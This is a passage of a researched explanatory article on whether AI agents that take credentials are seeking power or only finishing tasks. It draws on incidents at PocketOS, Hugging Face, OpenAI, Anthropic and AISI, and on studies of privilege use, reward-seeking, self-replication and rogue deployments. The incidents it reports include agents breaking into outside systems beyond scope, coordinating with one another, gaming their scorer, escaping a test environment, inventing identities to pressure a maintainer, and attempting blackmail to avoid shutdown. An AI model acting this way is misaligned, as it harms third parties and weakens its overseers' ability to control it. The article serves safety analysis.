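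Later on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files stored at Organization 1 and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped establish that both companies were looking at the same intrusion. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour. Both companies therefore support the account of events at Hugging Face, while the account of events inside OpenAI depends more on OpenAI's own records.

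### How the cases compare

| Case | Setting | Source of the credential | Use of the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Ordinary use | Found in an unrelated file | One request |
| Opus 4.6 and early Mythos Preview | Use and testing inside Anthropic | Found on the computer | For the task at hand |
| FBI statistics | Test with web access | Found online | Repeated queries |
| Mythos 5 | Security test with reduced safeguards | Created at PyPI, then found on another system | Several steps in one run |
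| Hugging Face | Security test with reduced safeguards | Issued, found and created | Shared between runs over several days |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Security test with reduced safeguards | Created from leftover signing material | Renewable while the store trusted the key |

Only the chain of events at OpenAI began with the misuse of an issued credential, a shared login for downloading software. In the other cases, a review of the access that people had meant to grant would have missed the credential that mattered. At PocketOS and Anthropic, it would have been more useful to check the computers that the agents could search, because the credentials were on them. That wouldn't have helped with keys on the open web, which only their owners or the issuing services could cancel.

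The largest intrusions happened in tests that asked models to carry out cyberattacks and removed some of their usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. Agents evidently look for credentials in ordinary use too, although the known cases were much smaller. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work for a paying customer, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for their own projects.

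We can't estimate how common this is from the number of known cases, because some cases are easier to notice than others. A missing production database is easy to notice, and Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. But volunteers found the FBI queries by searching for them, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only in a second search of its own records. If an agent used a colleague's token, finished its job and broke nothing, there might be no sign that would lead anyone to investigate.

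Most of the agents seem to have used a credential only for the immediate task. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent tried to keep the token or make another. But agents in OpenAI's systems created access that could outlast a task, including administrator accounts and a way to make new tokens. They also left credentials where agents in later tests could find them. The agents that used the signing material on July 19 ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the access had passed to agents that had no part in obtaining it.

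## Were these agents seeking power or trying to finish a task?

An agent can seek power and try to finish a task in the same act. OpenAI described an early example in its 2024 system card for the model o1. During a security test, the program o1 had to attack failed to start because of a fault in the test's setup. The model found it could reach the software that ran the test's programs, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from there. OpenAI called this benign and compared it to ordinary system administration, but also wrote that it reflected key elements of power-seeking, since the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible.

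Both descriptions are correct, since an agent can seek power as a means of finishing a task. This is usually called instrumental power-seeking. Someone who borrows a building's master key to fetch an umbrella from a locked office can then enter every room, even if they only want the umbrella. Some tests include this overlap in their definitions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language model to score responses for unintended intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that serve the assigned goal. An agent with a high score may therefore have been trying only to finish its task.

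An agent might want a login because one step of its task requires it, because access is often useful, or because it values access for its own sake. These motives should lead to different behaviour.

### Four tests

The simplest test for power-seeking is whether an agent takes more access than its task needs, but the result means little unless the agent could have chosen less and knew the difference. The PocketOS agent, for example, had found only one token, and even the company didn't know how much that token could do.

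Another test is whether the agent keeps its access after the task ends. Most agents stop running when they finish, and any keys they have copied stay where they left them. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to hold on to power. Renewing a token or creating a spare account with no work left to do would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking.

We can also check whether agents with unrelated goals collect the same kinds of access. If they do, a quirk of one task can't explain it. But they might collect it because it is useful for many tasks or because they value it for its own sake, and this test doesn't show which.

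The last test is whether an agent keeps acquiring access that no longer helps with its task. This comes closest to detecting a desire for access itself, but it requires ruling out two innocent explanations. The agent may wrongly believe that the access still helps, or it may search for keys out of habit whenever it gets stuck because training rewarded that behavior.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

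The best evidence on motive comes from three outside researchers whom OpenAI let examine its records of the July intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. The transcripts included the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out between actions.

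In ExploitGym, each agent must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the paper about the test and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by other means. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the intrusion, largely in the hope of finding records that would reveal how the scorer worked.

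Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
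| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a main reason. It was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, so nearly every agent had a reason connected with its test. But two thirds were also interested in credentials or infrastructure in general, as we would expect if they had come to treat access as broadly useful.

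The agents clearly took more access than their tasks needed. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how the intrusion would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines noted that it had a large budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental power-seeking in a fairly strong sense, although the agents sought power for a group that had formed on a message board three days earlier.

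Some agents also held back from using power they had. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines and decided on ethical grounds not to do either, though it kept using its other stolen credentials. More often, agents raised such concerns and carried on anyway. One noted that the intrusion was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

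The evidence on whether the agents tried to keep their access is mixed. The agent that started the message board sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time, so its work outlasted its run. But other agents knowingly risked or ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the rest. An agent that wanted power for itself would probably not have done this. When Hugging Face revoked its keys, one agent considered making a new token and then decided to wait, while another posted on the board that a credential had stopped working.

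The intrusion is weak evidence about whether agents with different goals behave alike. The agents had different programs to attack, but they were all taking the same test and trying to satisfy the same imagined scorer. They were also mostly stuck. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

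Many agents had the right flag days before they broke into Hugging Face, so they appear to have kept seeking access after it stopped helping. OpenAI's explanation is that they thought the flag wasn't enough. A better test is what an agent did when it learned that some access was useless for its purpose. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the scorer sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the intrusion, which suggests that it wanted access for the test. The general fall in activity afterwards is weaker evidence, because many agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably shut down by something outside their control.

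These findings are uncertain for several reasons. Wijk and colleagues had to leave reading most of the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels in the table carefully. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. About 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had altered, although every alteration the researchers found was a small experiment.

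The most important limit is that the study period ended on July 13, so it excludes the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion looks more like building lasting access than anything at Hugging Face does, and we know much less about why the agents did it.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking (scoring well by completing a task in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

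During a training run that contributed to the internal research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its security tests. The agents also rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest contributed most to the incident. Some became more willing to take risks as they used more reasoning effort.

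This account doesn't require any interest in power. A model that has often found answers in places it wasn't meant to look will keep looking there, and credentials give it more such places to search. Habit could even explain why agents collected credentials with no obvious connection to the scorer. But if training keeps rewarding a model for gaining access, the model might also come to value access itself. OpenAI found that the behaviour became more common during training, but its measurements don't show whether it was a habit, a deliberate means to an end, or something the model had begun to value.

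The question is even harder to answer when agents adopt goals from one another. In one case, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had asked it to attack only the test's target. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A group of agents like this can gain a lot of access even if most of them are only doing what another agent asked.

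### Recklessness in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September about the four intrusions by its own models, although it has so far studied only three of them in depth. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

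The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its run and changed what it saw. Just before the model committed to uploading its malicious package, stronger hints that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but didn't significantly change what it did. When Anthropic then added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

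This is hard to reconcile with a desire for real influence. An agent that wanted power should prefer real systems to simulated ones, because access to a simulation is useless once the exercise ends. Mythos 5 did the opposite when the evidence left no room for doubt. Its behaviour looks more like that of an agent so absorbed in an exercise that it explained away every inconvenient fact it could.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more turns had passed. A few turns of its own activity were enough to weaken the reminder's effect. In the same way, an agent could keep acquiring access after the reason for it has gone, without having planned to.

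In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade all these experiments. There is also some reason to doubt what Mythos 5 said about itself, because it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. The lack of stated ambition in its transcripts is therefore only modest evidence that it had none.

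### Resource acquisition and the word "rogue"

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, used language that sounds more like power-seeking. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) classified the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as "unauthorized resource acquisition" and placed them at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control).

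IST gave the same classification to a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent built on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who saw through them and refused. IST considers this the most worrying of the incidents. The agent was seeking power over a person as well as access to machines.

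IST's label describes what the agents took, not why they took it. IST agrees with the other investigators that the agents seemed focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, and not on any broader goal. The label is still useful to the victims, because Hugging Face had to replace its credentials whatever the agents wanted them for.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) responded to reports in September that OpenAI's agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, when they couldn't complete research tasks. Higgins argues that calling an agent "rogue" implies that it independently decided to do something prohibited, but nothing in those reports suggested that OpenAI had prohibited the intrusions. The company could have told its agents not to hack into anything, and in Higgins's view, calling them rogue excuses the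 company.

Higgins is right about responsibility. OpenAI chose to run the ExploitGym agents without its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In some incidents, the agents' instructions did prohibit the behaviour. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and many of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that they were out of scope. IST mentions another OpenAI model that had explicit instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment to post them publicly on GitHub.

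Higgins also denies that AI can take independent actions. If Higgins is right, "seeking power" and "trying to finish a task" are both figures of speech. The four tests would still be useful, because they show how an agent behaves under different conditions, which helps predict what it will do next. They don't settle who is to blame. A company that gives an agent a task and a way to get other people's keys is responsible for the result, even if the agent was only trying to finish the task.

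### Taking away the reason for a shortcut

Experimenters can change an agent's reasons one at a time, whereas they can't rerun a real intrusion with a different goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent short of cloud credits could take another team's credits without approval from finance, and an agent with a deadline could submit its job under a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it.

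Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and the rate depended heavily on the conditions. The counts below are calculated from the published differences between conditions of 210 runs each.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules vague, official route open | 14 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
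| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are a direct test of whether agents acquire things that don't help them. When agents could take the shortcut but had nothing to gain from it, they took it once. An agent that valued access or resources for their own sake would have had no reason not to take it. The rise from 4 to 37 when the official route was blocked also fits the view that the agents were trying to finish the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed from the transcripts, the agent had first tried the official route.

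In a smaller follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4, so most of these agents apparently needed only an acceptable way to stop.

The experiment has limits. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, and some shortcuts had little to do with access. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, so the totals reflect their behavior more than that of agents in general. Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in this experiment, but it was the model behind the PocketOS deletion, so a clean record on these seven tasks does little to guarantee how a model will behave elsewhere.

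### Choosing more privilege than necessary

The 544-scenario test mentioned earlier, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), measures excess access directly. Each scenario gave an agent five turns and six tools that could each do the job, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to privileges, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted how often the agent used a broader tool before trying all the limited ones.

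The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 picked a broader tool 5 times as its first choice, 13 times after trying one limited tool and 35 times after trying two. It seems to have chosen broader tools mainly when it doubted that anything else would work, since an agent that simply preferred privilege would have chosen them at the start.

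The kinds of privilege that agents chose also suggest that they were trying to finish a task rather than seek power. Most models were much more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B used administrator rights in 42.4% of the relevant scenarios, skipped a safety check in 45.7%, and chose a tool with an unnecessarily wide reach in 13.1%. Administrator rights and skipped checks remove obstacles, while a wider reach mostly adds control that the task doesn't require.

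A less reassuring result is that the most common excess for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet was making a lasting change when a temporary one would do, at 16.5% and 6.6% respectively. This nearly measures whether agents keep access for too long, but Yang and colleagues counted lasting changes of any kind, and the 6.6% amounts to six scenarios.

The setup may also make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. They couldn't know that an error was temporary or that the next limited tool would work, so trying a broader tool was sometimes a reasonable guess. An agent may also overlook how much power a tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that showing each tool's privilege cut premature use of the broader ones by half to two thirds in larger models. The labels would have helped agents that were looking for privilege to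 find it, but in most models they mainly delayed the switch until the agent had tried the standard tools.

*FORTIS* (2026), a similar test under ordinary conditions, traced excess privilege to mistaken ideas about what a task required. When a request covered several items, models assumed they needed a tool with access to everything, although they could have used a narrower tool on one item at a time. When a narrow tool lacked an optional feature, they treated this as permission to use a more powerful one. These mistakes don't suggest a desire for power, but they do mean that agents will regularly end up with more access than they need.

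### Pressure and the wish to please a grader

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave under pressure, using 5,874 simulated tasks that covered computer security, the spread of AI systems without human control, and biological and chemical hazards. In each task, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would achieve its goal, and was explicitly warned against the harmful one. The researchers then applied one of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival and the prospect of more power.

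Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, though the most effective kinds varied by model family. If the models had mainly been seeking power, the prospect of more power should have had a clearly larger effect than an ordinary deadline.

Tool names also had a large effect. One tool's name described forcing an increase in privileges to read a log. Giving such tools harmless-sounding names raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, though their functions and the warnings stayed the same. This suggests that some models avoid tools that sound like a grab for access but fail to recognise them under other names.

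The design's weakness is that the safe tool always returned an error, so the agent had to break the rule or fail. Sehwag and colleagues therefore measured how readily models break rules to finish a task, not whether they take access they don't need. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI is a closer parallel to the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models do what they think a grader rewards even when their developers want something else. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the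 leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore shifted behaviour by 78 percentage points in the late version and 16 in the earlier one. In a separate test with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat raised the average shift on coding-style questions from 33 points to 86.

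These results make it more credible that the scorer motivated the agents at Hugging Face. The experiment involved no credentials, so it doesn't show how a model behaves around them. The measurements mainly cover coding tasks, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

The method also can't show why a model wants to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want approval for its own sake, or might want it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. In the second case, the model would be seeking power by doing well on tests, but it would behave just like a model that cares only about its score until the grader no longer mattered.

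We therefore have fairly good evidence that agents seek access when their tasks are blocked, and some evidence that they stop seeking it when it is no longer useful. We have much less evidence about what agents do after they finish, because most of these experiments end when the task does. To find out whether agents keep access for its own sake, someone would have to give them working credentials, let them complete the task, and leave them running with nothing to do.

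## How far could access carry an agent towards lasting influence?

An agent that kept its credentials after finishing its task would rarely gain lasting influence from them alone, because somebody could cancel them. To have influence after that, it would need to have already used them to get something the owner can't easily take back, such as money in another account, computers that nobody has noticed, or people who depend on it.

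| Use of access | What the credential supplies | What else the agent needs | What is left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Somebody else's balance | A seller who accepts the payment | Whatever the agent bought |
| Renting computers | Machines charged to the account holder | A model to run on them and continuing payment | Nothing, once the provider stops the machines |
| Reading private information | Files and messages | A use for them | Any copies |
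| Acting in someone's name | A sender whom others trust | A person or program that complies | Whatever the recipient has already done |
| Being the only administrator | The only working login | An owner who can't quickly reset or rebuild the system | Everything, if the owner has no other way in |

### Making money

With a payment credential, an agent can spend its owner's money immediately, up to any limit the owner or bank has set. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classified more than 1,000 public programs that connect agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. AISI looked only at public listings, so the trend doesn't show how much money agents move.

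An agent that spends someone else's money will eventually run out, so it also needs an income. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. In a separate experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI running a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

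Both agents had money and permission to spend it, which is all that a payment credential supplies, but they lacked commercial judgement. Four days is very little time to start a business, though, and newer models may do better.

### Renting computers

An agent with a cloud login can start machines within minutes, and the provider charges the account holder. If the agent has to pay for the machines itself, $5,000 covers about ten days on one that costs $20 an hour.

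The agent also needs a model to run. Its program is small and easy to copy, but the model usually runs on the developer's servers. An agent that moved its program to a rented machine would still need an API key, which the developer can cancel, or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. According to 80,000 Hours, in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to their weights, so one employee's login wasn't enough. The agent could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but it would then be running on a different and probably weaker model.

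Even a copy of the weights might not be much use to the agent that made it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an agent may also include its memory, its current instructions and a group of helpers. It may also want to achieve its goal itself, in which case a copy's success wouldn't satisfy it. This affects whether an agent would have any reason to copy itself, but makes little difference to the company whose account pays for the copy.

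In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto new machines and stay there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

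AISI stresses that the tasks are simplified and that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Averages over separate tasks also overstate how often an agent would complete the whole process. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four consecutive stages would pass all four 13% of the time. It would need about an 84% chance at each stage to have an even chance overall. But a 13% success rate is enough for an agent that can keep trying without anyone noticing its failures.

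As of late October 2026, AISI had not announced newer RepliBench results on its blog. The closest later measurement is from Palisade Research, a US group that tested whether agents could break into machines and copy a model onto them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that success rose within a year from about 5% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Palisade had told the agents to do this, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the machines were deliberately vulnerable. The outside experts Live Science consulted worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own. Still, copying would weaken an owner's main remedy, because shutting down one machine isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere, as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate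 onto new machines* (2026) explains.

### Private information and borrowed names

An agent can keep copied information after losing the login that gave access to it, but much of that information quickly loses value. A stolen password is useless once the owner changes it, and news of a merger is worth little after the announcement. A personal secret may stay valuable for longer because it gives leverage over somebody. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. But blackmail works only if the victim gives in, and the victim learns from the attempt that something is wrong.

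What an agent can achieve under a trusted name also depends on how people respond. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a security exercise run 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took action against real people or organisations. The agent that invented identities to get malicious code into an open-source project had first researched the project's maintainers. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their coding tools, to run harmful programs. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

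The agent's accounts could only ask for the code to be approved. With the maintainer's login, the agent might have been able to approve it. A stolen credential can therefore replace a person's cooperation when a system accepts an account's approval as the person's, but not when somebody else has to read the request and agree.

Some of the access outlasted the run that created it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

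That vigilance may become less reliable. In separate studies of political conversations, AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's minds. In September 2026 it also reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Sole control of a city's network

An agent would have much more leverage if nobody else could run the system. A human administrator in San Francisco was in a similar position in 2008.

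Terry Childs was a senior network engineer and the only administrator of FiberWAN, a network that more than 65 city departments used. Courthouse News reports that after years of conflict with the city, and amid worries about layoffs, he left with the network's passwords and the backup copies of its configuration. He refused when managers asked for the passwords. According to Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2013), he claimed that some configurations were his intellectual property and that handing over the passwords might expose them. He had also stored the passwords where a power cut would erase them.

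The city couldn't administer its network for 12 days, but the network kept running. CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* reports that police arrested Childs on July 12 and that a court set bail at $5 million. He gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom at a secretly arranged meeting in jail. Two days later the court refused to release him or lower his bail.

Childs had been the network's legitimate administrator, but that didn't give him a right to keep the city out. A jury convicted him in 2010 of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. California Courts of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013) records that the jury put the damage at over $200,000, and that he was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to pay more than $1.4 million. ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says* reports that the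 appeal court upheld the conviction and the payment order.

Sole control got Childs little more than a private meeting with the mayor. This was partly because the departments could keep working, which gave the city time, and partly because the city could jail him.

The owner's cost of managing without the holder limits this kind of leverage. Suppose a system costs $500,000 to rebuild, the work takes 20 days, and each day without control costs $10,000. Refusing to negotiate would cost the owner $700,000, so the owner has no financial reason to concede more than that. If the owner has a safe copy of the configuration and can rebuild in two days for $50,000, the limit falls to $70,000. This is why it mattered that Childs had taken the backups. The limit would be far higher for a system that keeps patients alive or controls a power grid, because people could die each day the owner was without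 control.

Nobody could arrest an agent in Childs's position or pressure it with the threat of prison. But its operator could stop it and search its files for the password, whereas the city couldn't search Childs's memory. Many systems also run at a cloud provider that can restore the customer's access whatever the administrator does. An agent would have the strongest hold over a system that the owner runs on its own machines, with no current backup and nobody else who understands it.

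### Small deployments inside AI companies

An agent at an AI company has some unusual advantages because the company has many computers and its staff already let agents use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents there could start a "rogue deployment", defined as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored their models.

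METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. The means came largely from inherited access. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for. The likely motive was to get more resources for a difficult task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

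These limits came mostly from poor judgement. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and at anticipating what an opponent would do. To keep a deployment going, an agent would have to make many decisions of that kind, and one mistake could expose it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model estimated that a real one would be caught within days or at most weeks.

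METR depended on the companies' cooperation. The companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the release of their information, and they could remove private details from the report. METR acknowledges that wanting to keep good relations influenced some of its judgements, but it stands by its conclusions. It expected robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

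The July intrusion into Hugging Face was an unplanned test of these conclusions. It doesn't quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for an authorised test. But the agents went on to do things that nobody at OpenAI knew about or had permitted, and about 700 of them were involved, so the intrusion is hard to call small.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's machines, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by itself in the meantime. Once OpenAI's staff acted on the alert of July 19, they took less than a day to stop the tests and remove the administrator accounts that agents had created. This quick response supports METR's view that agents couldn't withstand a determined shutdown. It also suggests that the time before anyone starts a shutdown matters more than the shutdown itself. The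 agents were easy to stop partly because OpenAI ran the models behind them. An agent with its own copy of a model, on machines that its developer doesn't control, would be harder to stop.

### Does access add up to loss of control?

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research expect that access could eventually carry an agent to lasting influence. They sort losses of control by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest degree, "deviation", covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and too small to count as a national event by US government standards. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The incidents of 2026 appear to be deviations. The deletion at PocketOS was serious for the company and its customers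 but took nine seconds, while the July intrusion lasted for days but ended once people responded.

Stix and colleagues think competition will push companies and governments to give more capable systems more important work and wider access. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with bad goals or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, they consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat.

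This argument depends on how the risk changes over time. If the yearly risk were, for illustration, a constant 2%, the chance of at least one trigger would be 33% after 20 years and 64% after 50, and would eventually approach certainty. But if better engineering halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total would never exceed about 33%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the probability or regard disaster as inevitable. They recommend keeping the state of vulnerability permanently suspended through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

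The opposing view is that borrowed access can't add up indefinitely because people take it back. Each of the large incidents ended when somebody cancelled credentials, and the organisations then changed their practices. After its July incident, for example, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that works during tests rather than afterwards. It also admitted that it had been slow to reconsider the risk of giving agents open internet access as models improved. So far, institutions have mostly responded after an incident, which is good enough as long as they can recover from every incident.

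Arbel and colleagues, scholars of law and philosophy, give a more ambitious reason for optimism. They argue that an agent's need for resources gives people leverage over it, though people who worry about AI usually treat that need as a reason to expect trouble. An agent can't run without computing power, and it can't achieve much without money or legal rights. If misbehaving means losing resources, a competent agent has a reason to behave well, whether or not it cares about the law.

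Taking resources from agents as a penalty can deter them only if the law can identify which agent to penalise. In one hypothetical case, a householder lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Along the way, an agent enters default passwords and connects the house to a defence contractor's network. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

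Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would have a master key, and the law would recognise only actions that carry its digital signature. The AI with that key, called the keyholder, could issue limited tokens to others, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. It would have to choose carefully, because an agent with full access and different goals could spend everything, and the keyholder would have no legal remedy. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect A-corps to come under the control of agents that share goals, so that a fine on the company would affect the agents responsible.

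One objection is that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that the agent would at least gather its resources where courts could see and confiscate them. They add that a lawful way to prosper would make breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to help stop a rogue. These replies are persuasive for agents weaker than the courts, but much less so for an agent that could resist confiscation, which is the case the objection is about. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem.

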